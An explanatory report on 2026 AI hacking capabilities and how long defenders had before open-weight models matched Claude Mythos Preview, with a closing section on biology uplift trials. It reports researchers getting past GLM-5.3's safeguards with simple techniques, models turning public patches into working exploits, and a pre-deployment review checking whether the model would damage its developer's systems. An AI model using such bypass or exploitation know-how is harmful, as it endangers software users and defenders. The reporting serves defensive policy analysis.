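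With only 18 cases, a few very long attacks could raise the average substantially. Bilge and Dumitraș treat the durations they measured as minimums, because the records began in February 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier. Their method also missed most of the 43 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had identified over the same years, including many that attackers had used against selected targets. The study couldn't include flaws that never became public.

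If AI abuse started on the day of a closed model's release and stayed hidden for 312 days, the first report would come just over ten months after release. UK AISI puts downloadable models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, so a hospital that waited for this report would start its work roughly three to six months after attackers could download an equally capable model.

That is only an illustration, not a forecast. The NCSC says the tools in use in autumn 2026 are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future ones may be quieter. Criminals who attack thousands of websites will usually be noticed sooner than spies who attack thirty organisations. But the 312 days end when a flaw becomes public, and investigators of an AI attack must also establish that AI was involved.

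One of the study's findings partly supports waiting. Once a flaw became public, the volume of attacks using it increased by up to 100,000 times, so a defender who acted immediately on the news could have avoided most of the attacks. But criminals read the same announcements, and exploits appeared within 30 days for 42 per cent of the flaws that Bilge and Dumitraș tracked after disclosure.

### Reasons to wait

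Early warnings can be wrong, or at least premature. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. When it published that version later that year, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Language models did eventually become useful to fraudsters, so the concern had a basis. But a school that spent its 2019 security budget on protection against GPT-2 would have gained little.

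Preparation also takes money and attention away from other problems. The security consultancy TrustedSec argues in *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing* that most organisations have more to fear from ransomware, stolen passwords and old equipment exposed to the internet than from a surge of AI-discovered flaws. It says a security team that concentrates on the surge may neglect these familiar threats.

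Real attacks can show defenders where a forecast had them looking in the wrong place. In September 2026, the security writer Adrian Sanabria saw good evidence that attackers were using AI to write better phishing emails and carry out parts of their operations, but no increase in zero-days. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) suggests that criminals were earning enough from years-old flaws that they had no reason to do extra work. The autumn reports support this. The FBI found that ARTEX was especially good at exploiting systems that organisations tend to overlook, such as supplier portals and old services left running.

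A hospital that had prepared mainly for unknown flaws in its most important software would have focused on the wrong weaknesses. After the attacks, the FBI could give more precise advice. It told organisations to concentrate on weaknesses that lead directly to critical systems, instead of ranking them by general severity, and to set up their systems to cancel stolen passwords automatically, because people react too slowly. The attacks showed more clearly than any test on a simulated network had which neglected systems criminals would choose.

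Saxe, like Kapoor and Narayanan, mainly objects to restricting models before harm appears, not to preparing for it. In July, Saxe wrote that "the sky is not falling" and that the crisis implied by supporters of restrictions had not arrived, but still wanted defenders to use AI to repair old systems faster.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the strongest recent claim based on an absence of reported harm. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert was sceptical of calls to restrict open-weight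 models, but accepted that the danger to computer systems was much more tangible than the earlier, hypothetical worries about GPT-4 and biology.

Lambert went further on 6 October, a date given in the web host Donweb's article *GLM-5.3*. Lambert assumed that GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for over a month, had reached the level of ability that caused the alarm in April, yet little seemed to have changed since. Lambert concluded that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". There would have been more incidents, but this would have looked like an acceleration rather than a new order of risk. Lambert also pointed out that people who expected unprecedented harm from current open-weight models had made a prediction that could turn out false.

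Then a wave of announcements revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab. Some people called it "Black October". On 25 October, Lambert and a colleague, Florian Brand, asked in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* whether they had been wrong. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier post but was now "nervous" about it. Lambert wasn't sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry makes software, and gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe.

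The October announcements are weaker evidence against Lambert than they look. A disclosed flaw isn't an attack, and often means that a defender found the flaw before an attacker did. Lambert also noted that finding a flaw is only one step towards harm. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

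The attacks that came to light later are more relevant, because they show how little anyone could conclude from the apparent quiet in early October. Attackers had been using ARTEX since August, and the rise the NCSC reported in November had begun in September. On the day Donweb gives for Lambert's post, a Japanese minister was asking the public to protect itself against the consequences of leaked data. Lambert read the available evidence fairly, but much of the evidence about that period wasn't public yet.

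None of this proves Lambert's conclusion wrong. The FBI lists GLM among the models ARTEX can use, but neither the FBI nor the NCSC attributes the autumn's attacks to GLM-5.3. Faster and cheaper attacks on familiar weaknesses also look a lot like an acceleration.

The claim about April is harder to support. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, software companies had been using advanced models to fix flaws for months. If the weights of Mythos had been public in April, attackers would have had them before most of that work was done. A fairly calm September, after five months of repairs, is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened in April.

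### How much a quiet month should change anyone's mind

Suppose a hospital's security chief thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that criminals have started using a new capability. If they have, there is a 20 per cent chance of a public report within a month. If they haven't, there will be no report (ignoring false alarms). A month passes without a report.

A quiet month was certain if there was no abuse, and 80 per cent likely if there was. By Bayes' rule, which combines an earlier belief with new evidence, the chance that abuse is under way becomes:

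(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

So the security chief should lower the estimate from 50 per cent to 44 per cent, too small a change to justify cancelling a project. If 90 per cent of abuse came to light within a month, the estimate should fall to 9 per cent after the same quiet month. How much a quiet month should change the estimate depends almost entirely on how quickly people detect and report abuse.

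Further months without a report lower the likelihood of abuse only slowly. If each month brings the same 20 per cent chance of a report, the security chief should still think abuse 21 per cent likely after six months without one. The figure drops below 10 per cent only after ten such months, and by then an open-weight model would probably have caught up.

A lack of reports is stronger evidence against many attacks than against one. If the capability had led to ten attacks, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being reported within the month, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 11 per cent. A month without reports would then reduce the security chief's estimate from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent. This calculation somewhat overstates the effect, because real attacks aren't fully independent. The same group may hide all of its work equally well.

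Lambert had seen no collapse of public services in a month, which was good evidence that none had happened, since nobody could have missed one. It was much weaker evidence that no criminals or spies were quietly using the new models.

### Who can afford to wait

A defender who waits for the first reported abuse is counting on somebody else to be the first victim. That works when attackers hit one target at a time and the defender can respond before the next attack. The ARTEX cases show how it can fail. Some intruders went from choosing a target to controlling important parts of its systems in under three hours. One attack on users of a cloud backup service gave the attackers a route to more than 2,250 of those users' customers, who had no earlier victim to learn from.

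Some losses also can't be repaired. The Japanese leaks reported between April and mid-October involved about 260 million personal records, counting people more than once if several companies lost their data. The government advised people to stop reusing passwords and to be careful with unexpected messages. But a patient can't replace a leaked medical history the way they can a password. If a stolen record or an interrupted operation can do permanent harm, the hospital has to weigh the cost of preparing too early against a loss that later spending can't undo.

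Preparation time matters just as much. The FBI's December warning includes a list of internet addresses linked to the attacks, which a security team can check and block within a day or so. Nobody could have compiled that list before the attacks, so the team loses nothing by waiting for it. The hospital can't wait in the same way, because its replacement project takes five months.

Between these two extremes, a hospital can start with work that is useful even if the forecast is wrong. According to the NCSC, good basic security would prevent nearly everything it had seen. An administrator who removed old supplier accounts and disconnected forgotten servers in the spring would have been better protected in the autumn, whether or not anyone had predicted ARTEX. Expensive defences against a single threat are harder to decide on. A hospital can get the plans and the money for them approved based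 on test results, then wait to buy them until someone reports an attack. If planning and approval take three of the five months, the hospital needs two months after the report instead of five.

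## What happened with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026?

Nearly all the dates from which one could count defenders' preparation time are public for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has disclosed when its staff began using the model. A reporter revealed the model a month after they started, and other developers have since published the weights of models that come close to it. Defenders had between one week and eight months to prepare, depending on which dates one chooses, but those who waited for an official report of rising attacks had no time.

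### From internal use to general release

Anthropic saw signs of very strong general abilities while it was still training Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before giving its staff wide access, the first time it had held such a review. The reviewers wanted to be confident that the model wouldn't damage Anthropic's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

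The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, when Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. They included a draft announcement in which Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in hacking and expected a wave of similar models to outpace defenders. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that the model existed and that "early access customers" were already trying it.

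On 7 April Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview, published its system card and launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model only for defensive security work. Epoch AI describes Glasswing as an initiative of more than $100 million. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it wasn't putting on general sale. Some of its staff doubted that Mythos Preview should ever go on general sale, according to eWeek's *Anthropic May Open Mythos Cyber AI to the Public Within Weeks*.

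On 9 June, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, generally available. It had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on the same day.

### What the model could do

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and turn them into working attacks, without human help. UK AISI tested whether it could carry out the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which no earlier model had completed. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

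The model kept improving after the announcement. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. "Mythos-level" hacking can therefore mean the level of the April version, the May version or Mythos 5, which scored modestly higher again on standard tests. The date when open-weight models caught up depends on which version is meant.

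Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws was less new than its ability to exploit them. Anthropic had already reported that its previous model, Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe, equal to almost a fifth of the severe flaws it fixed in 2025. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

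Other closed models soon came close. Fortune (2026) reported three days after the announcement that OpenAI was preparing a model that might match Mythos Preview. UK AISI had tested that model, GPT-5.5, by the end of April. It completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts and did better than Mythos Preview on some narrower tasks. Axios concluded that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. That was true for the Glasswing partners, whose exclusive access to this level of ability had lasted about three weeks. But GPT-5.5 was also closed, so the window for everyone else was still open.

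### When open-weight models caught up

The earliest candidate for the end of the window is the release of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai made available with open weights on 16 June, or 13 June according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. SecureWorld rates it roughly level with Mythos at detecting flaws in code. But finding flaws was the part of Mythos Preview's advance that Epoch AI could not confirm, so matching it there is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 had caught up. GLM-5.2 was also much weaker than Mythos Preview at attacking whole networks.

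Kimi K3's weights followed on 27 July. The model completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, which might be enough for a criminal with ten possible victims. However, it was still far behind at writing exploits.

The case for GLM-5.3, the next Z.ai model, is much stronger. On 29 September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Donweb's *GLM-5.3* reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

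Other tests were less favourable to GLM-5.3. In October the security company Irregular reported that the model had completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models. In Z.ai's own results, reported by eWeek, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, just ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, it scored 54.4 per cent, compared with 78.0 for Mythos 5.

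These results conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with the model it had announced in April, and Z.ai compared it with the one from June. The tests also count success differently, since ExploitBench gives partial credit for unfinished exploits. Even so, Mythos 5's modest improvement probably doesn't account for a gap of almost 24 points.

Commercial interests don't resolve the question either. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open-weight models are dangerous. Z.ai had a strong reason to advertise parity with Mythos 5, but it published a result showing its model well behind.

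The last candidate is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's new simulated networks. One of these is a small company that follows basic security advice, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. UK AISI had to disable the safeguards on Mythos 5 for the comparison, but it used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot sells it, and that model did not refuse any requests.

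Moonshot had tried to make the model less dangerous by cutting hacking material from its training data, as Constantin (2026) reported on 23 October in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot had measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. The model still matched Mythos 5 at attacking whole networks, which suggests that exploit-writing is only one part of the skill, since an intruder can often get far into a network with stolen passwords and old flaws.

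Late August is the better end date for building exploits, the ability that made Mythos Preview alarming in April, and early November is better for complete attacks on networks with reasonable defences. A defender who is unsure which matters more should plan for August, because being ready early does less harm than being late.

The date of 28 August is approximate because it was calculated by counting two weeks from Z.ai's announcement. Lambert wrote on 6 October that the weights had been public for more than a month, so they appeared by 5 September at the latest. The intervals that end with GLM-5.3 are therefore at most eight days too short.

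Attackers' budgets also affect the date. In the last week of August, Z.ai published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. On 4 September, a programmer estimated on the blog jyn.dev that $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware would run it, an amount an individual could save. The smaller model had no hacking scores of its own, and the programmer only assumed that it would be about as good as the full version or slightly worse.

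### How many days defenders had

The table gives the number of days from each possible start date to each possible end date. It includes 12 May, when Health-ISAC sent hospitals its bulletin about Mythos Preview.

| Counting from | To GLM-5.2, 16 June | To GLM-5.3, about 28 August | To Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use, 24 February | 112 | 185 | 253 |
| Leak, 26 March | 82 | 155 | 223 |
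| System card and Glasswing, 7 April | 70 | 143 | 211 |
| Health-ISAC bulletin, 12 May | 35 | 108 | 176 |
| General release of Fable 5, 9 June | 7 | 80 | 148 |
| British report of rising attacks, 24 November | −161 | −88 | −20 |

The length of the gap depends more on the starting date than on which of the two later models marks the end. The gap to GLM-5.3 is 185 days from internal use and 80 days from general release, a difference of 105 days. Ending at Kimi K3.1 Pro instead adds 68 days.

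The two later models arrived 4.7 and 6.9 months after 7 April, within the four to seven months that UK AISI had measured for earlier models. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but other developers took no longer than usual to match it, so the size of the jump gave defenders no extra time.

As with any withheld model, the 80 days from general release understate how much warning defenders had, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 63 days before that release. The count also depends on which model's release is used. GPT-5.5 was almost as capable and came out in April, and GLM-5.3 followed 120 days after UK AISI published its GPT-5.5 results on 30 April.

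If the hospital that needs five months to replace its exposed equipment had started when Anthropic's staff got the model, it would have finished on 24 July, five weeks before GLM-5.3's weights were released. If it had started at the leak, it would have finished two days before that release. If it had started on 7 April, it would have finished ten days after the release, and if it had started with the Health-ISAC bulletin, 45 days after. If it had waited for general release, it would have finished on 9 November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was also already out.

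### Who learned when

No hospital could have started preparing in February, because only Anthropic knew about the model's abilities then, and it may not have known about the hacking ability in particular. The early signs that prompted the 24-hour review concerned the model's general abilities. Anthropic knew about the hacking ability by 26 March at the latest, because the leaked draft describes it.

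The early-access customers were next, and were using the model by the day of the leak, at least 155 days before GLM-5.3. Anthropic used results from government organisations and other outside testers in its risk assessment, so they also had the model before 7 April.

The leak gave everyone else 12 more days of warning than the official announcement did, but few could have used them. Readers learned that a model called Mythos existed and that Anthropic feared its effect on security. They didn't learn which tasks it could do, how it compared with human experts or what an attack would cost. A bank's security department might have called its suppliers, but a hospital administrator had nothing to put in a budget request.

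Large organisations moved fast after 7 April. CyberScoop described a joint response to Mythos that month whose contributors included Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, and Heather Adkins, Google's security chief. Another 70 security and technology executives edited or reviewed it. These people already had teams, and many could call someone at Anthropic.

The Glasswing partners were notified on the same date as the public, but their notice was much better because they could run the model on their own code and see which flaws it found. Hospitals waited another 35 days for the Health-ISAC bulletin, a quarter of the time between the announcement and GLM-5.3.

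### Why the February risk report left the model out

On 24 February, the day its staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic published one of its regular reports on the dangers of its models. The report didn't cover Mythos Preview. In April, the system card showed when internal use had begun. Readers noticed that the dates matched, and some asked whether Anthropic had followed its own rules.

Anthropic's safety policy, which it had revised the same day, requires a risk report to cover every publicly deployed model, but an internal model only "when we determine" that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. The critics' best evidence is the 24-hour review, because a company that takes an unprecedented precaution before letting its own staff use a model presumably suspects that the model is riskier than its predecessors.

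One reasonable reply is that suspecting a risk isn't the same as determining that there is one, and the full extent of the hacking ability may have become clear only in later tests. Another is that if Anthropic had wanted to keep the model out of the report, it could have waited one more day before giving staff access, and nobody would have had grounds to ask. Outsiders also can't tell which of the two events came first that day.

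The omission probably harmed network defenders less than the dates suggest. The system card lists four categories of catastrophic risk covered by Anthropic's policy: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for models that act against their developers' wishes, and one for automated research. Criminal hacking isn't among them. Anthropic also says the policy did not require it to hold Mythos Preview back, and it judged the model's overall catastrophic risk to be low.

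So a February report that covered the model might have mentioned software flaws only in passing. Outsiders would still have learned, 42 days before the announcement, that Anthropic had a model significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. That could have interested a government testing institute, but for a hospital it would have been another warning too vague to act on.

### Did the time produce fixes?

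Mozilla shows what a well-prepared defender could do. After getting access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the results equally to the model and to the team's own progress in directing AI models and filtering out false alarms. Mozilla had practised with Opus 4.6, so a team that started in April without such practice would probably have achieved less.

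Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", and told other teams that they might have to put everything else aside to get there. Mozilla could do that because it employs full-time security engineers, controls its own code and can send updates straight to its users. Few organisations that depend on software have any of these advantages.

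Progress elsewhere was slower. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported that the security company VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws in it marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent.

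The ledger can't cover everything Glasswing achieved. Fasano and colleagues credit the partners with finding more than 10,000 flaws, and Mozilla alone fixed more bugs in April than VulnCheck counted in total, though perhaps not all with the model's help. Some maintainers may also have fixed flaws that the ledger still lists as open. But even if maintainers had fixed five times as many of the ledger's flaws as it shows, almost four in five would remain unfixed.

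Finding flaws now took little effort, but somebody still had to confirm each report, write a fix that didn't break anything else and release it. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software often lack the resources to do this. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that they may also lack access to models like Mythos.

Then users have to install the fix. Many systems go without available fixes for months or years, according to IAPS. The blog jyn.dev calls installation the main obstacle, because critical systems may need a technician on site or a careful step-by-step rollout to avoid interruptions. A fix for Linux does not help a power company that still runs Windows Server 2012. The blog says hospitals and local governments are the least likely to find money for this work, and warns that the biggest risk is a backlog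 of reported flaws that nobody fixes.

BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* had predicted roughly this outcome, with Glasswing giving well-resourced defenders a temporary advantage. It also cited Anthropic's view that securing critical infrastructure might take years while AI advanced in months. On that timescale, neither 143 days nor 211 could have been enough for everyone, though they were enough for a browser maker to clear much of its backlog.

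### When a fix tells attackers where to look

A side effect of fixing flaws faster is that each published fix shows attackers where a flaw is, exposing anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Security specialists call the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it the patch gap. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update, but the changed code of an open-source program is public.

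In June 2026 Anthropic published a study of how well its models could turn software fixes back into attacks, which used to require rare expertise. Given 18 recent Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight without human help. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Each Windows attack gave an intruder with a limited account full control of the machine. When researchers switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's publicly available models, those models could also build exploits, but fewer.

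Epoch AI then tested whether an open-weight model could do the same. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment with GLM-5.3 on the six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The experiment was meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. The model had up to 48 hours for each version and could use only information that was public when that version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

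GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six, each time building a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the computing for each version cost about $1,000. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, though the team had described it as a security exercise.

A real beginner would have found it harder. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. An attacker would have to do some version of that preparation before paying $1,000 a time. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome without success, but they don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models or better instructions.

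The results also can't show that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos Preview, which succeeded on only eight of 18. Anthropic counted individual fixes, many of which may be of little use to an attacker, whereas Ament and colleagues counted browser versions, each of which required only one usable combination of flaws. Against the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a flaw that had no published fix. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October.

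That last detail tempers Mozilla's optimism. Firefox's team was among the best prepared, with early access to Mythos Preview and months of intensive repairs, yet a downloadable model could still break into the browser in the autumn. Mozilla's work may well have made Firefox harder to break into, since the model had to combine several flaws, but removing old flaws doesn't shorten the patch gap.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. If Mozilla publishes a fix just after one update, users may wait seven days for the next, and GLM-5.3 needed two days at most. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them out of test versions faster. Browser makers can do both, but a hospital that tests every update for a month before installing it has a patch gap of at least a month, whatever its suppliers do.

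A browser maker that took Anthropic's June study as a warning had about 80 days to speed up its releases before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If it waited for proof that an open-weight model could do it, it had to wait until Epoch AI published its full report on 29 October, when anyone could already have been running the model for two months.

### Anthropic's forecasts

Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, expected defenders to have longer. In June he warned that advanced hacking capabilities could reach open-weight models within seven to ten months, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026), published on 24 June. Counted from that day, the range runs from late January to late April 2027, but GLM-5.3's weights came out after 65 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro's after 133.

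Around the same time, eWeek reported that Anthropic considered itself six to 18 months ahead of open-source models. In *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Anthropic expected such abilities to be widely accessible "within months". That forecast was right, but it is hard to plan around.

Clinton may have had a higher level of ability in mind than GLM-5.3's, and "within" seven to ten months doesn't mean at least seven. But many listeners would have taken this as a deadline. A hospital that planned to finish its work on 24 January, the start of Clinton's range, would be ready almost five months after GLM-5.3's weights appeared and nearly 12 weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro's. It would have done better to add UK AISI's four to seven months to the date of the April announcement, which gives a range of 7 August to 7 November. Both models arrived in that period.

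Clinton also expected about 18 hard months once attackers had these capabilities. That period will last until the end of February 2028 if it began with GLM-5.3, or until early May if it began with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The rise in attacks that British officials reported in November fits the forecast, although nobody has tied it to either model. Eighteen months looks optimistic for organisations whose equipment can't be updated, because they will stay exposed until they can afford to replace it.

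## Do the same dates matter for biology and voice fraud?

The right starting date depends on the kind of harm. Anyone defending against an engineered virus has to act on test results, because the first confirmed attack could kill thousands of people. A company worried about cloned voices can wait longer, because most of the losses are money and it can tell its staff in a day to call back on a known number before paying anyone. AI developers warned about biology in 2025 without an attack to cite, whereas American regulators ruled on cloned voices only after a case had made national news.

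### Three warnings in 2025

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the internet and writes long reports. OpenAI rated the tool's biological danger Medium, on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical, because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. A High rating would mean it could meaningfully help novices create one. In its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to do this and that it expected them to reach that point in the near future. It also urged others to prepare, for instance by guarding dangerous materials better.

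Toner cited that sentence in April as an example of a clear forecast. She judged that the adaptation buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, and that work on defences should start. Besides screening and protective equipment, she suggested vaccines that work against many pathogens, factories that can scale up quickly, and better disease monitoring.

The second warning came in May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It had anticipated this possibility with its previous model and wanted to test the protections before they became necessary. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous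 Safety Rules*, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

In June OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach a High rating in biology (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*). On 17 July it gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, which can search the web and operate a browser. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI argued that recent improvements each looked minor but that enough of them together could bring a model to the High threshold. It used almost the same words about GPT-5 the following month.

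### Why "on the cusp" is weak notice

These warnings specify the users (novices) and the threat (pathogens that already exist), but they give no date or probability. "Cannot rule out" would be true of both a model with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous and one with a 95 per cent chance. It can also become true because the tests got too easy, even if the model is no better at helping a terrorist.

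The wording suits the decision the developers had to make. Anthropic could switch on its protections early, and said it might remove or adjust them if the model turned out not to need them. A low standard of evidence makes sense for a precaution that is so easy to undo. A health ministry that wants money for a vaccine factory needs stronger evidence, because it cannot persuade a treasury with "we have not yet determined."

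The outside experts' assessment in the ChatGPT agent card is more useful to such a ministry than the rating. Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version that had not been trained to refuse requests. They thought graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would gain most, because they already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still lack practical skill, and the model made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The experts were worried about a novice with resources who kept going anyway.

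That is still an opinion about what people would do with a model. To find out, somebody has to watch them do it.

### What an uplift trial found

An uplift trial measures how much better people do with AI than without it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give both the same tasks, and let only one group use AI. This differs from testing the model alone because, even when the model can give the right answer, the person using it may ask the wrong question, miss an error or mishandle the sample.

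The largest public trial in a real laboratory ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, while developers were issuing their warnings. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone with harmless materials on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which methods or supplies to use.

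Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, but chance could plausibly explain the gap. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

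The mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into virologists in eight weeks, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Five people in the internet group finished, so about 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, the trial would probably still have found no significant difference.

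Trials done entirely on computers have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, multiplying their odds of a right answer by 4.16. UK AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists another trial, in which the uplift was 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Sonnet 4.

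These results are consistent with each other if AI mainly helps with thinking and planning, and hands-on skill remains the obstacle. That is somewhat reassuring about novices, but less so about everyone else. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of beginners provides little evidence about how much AI would help people with that training.

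Toner said that people could foresee the capability, not that models already had it, so the laboratory trial doesn't really show that she was wrong. But the trial does make it less clear how soon the capability would arrive.

Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, 180 days after their last session and almost a year after OpenAI's "on the cusp" statement. A government that waited for this evidence would have learned about models that their developers had since replaced. By the summer, developers' statements had become a little firmer. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.8 as plausibly able to help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons, but did not treat it as able to help experts with new ones.

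### Open-weight models have caught up on knowledge

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) has the most recent comparison. Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models, including its own Beam, on a test of practical molecular biology written by the biosecurity group SecureBio. The test has 200 questions, each with four to ten statements, and a model must pick every true statement and no false ones. A score of 33 per cent is better than the median expert's. All 13 models scored above 43 per cent, and Kimi K3 scored highest, at 59.3 per cent.

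In April, SecureBio had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark. The model scored 56.2 per cent, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. Kimi K3 scored three points higher, but the difference doesn't mean much because the two groups ran their tests separately. Still, an open-weight model had evidently caught up on these questions within about three and a half months.

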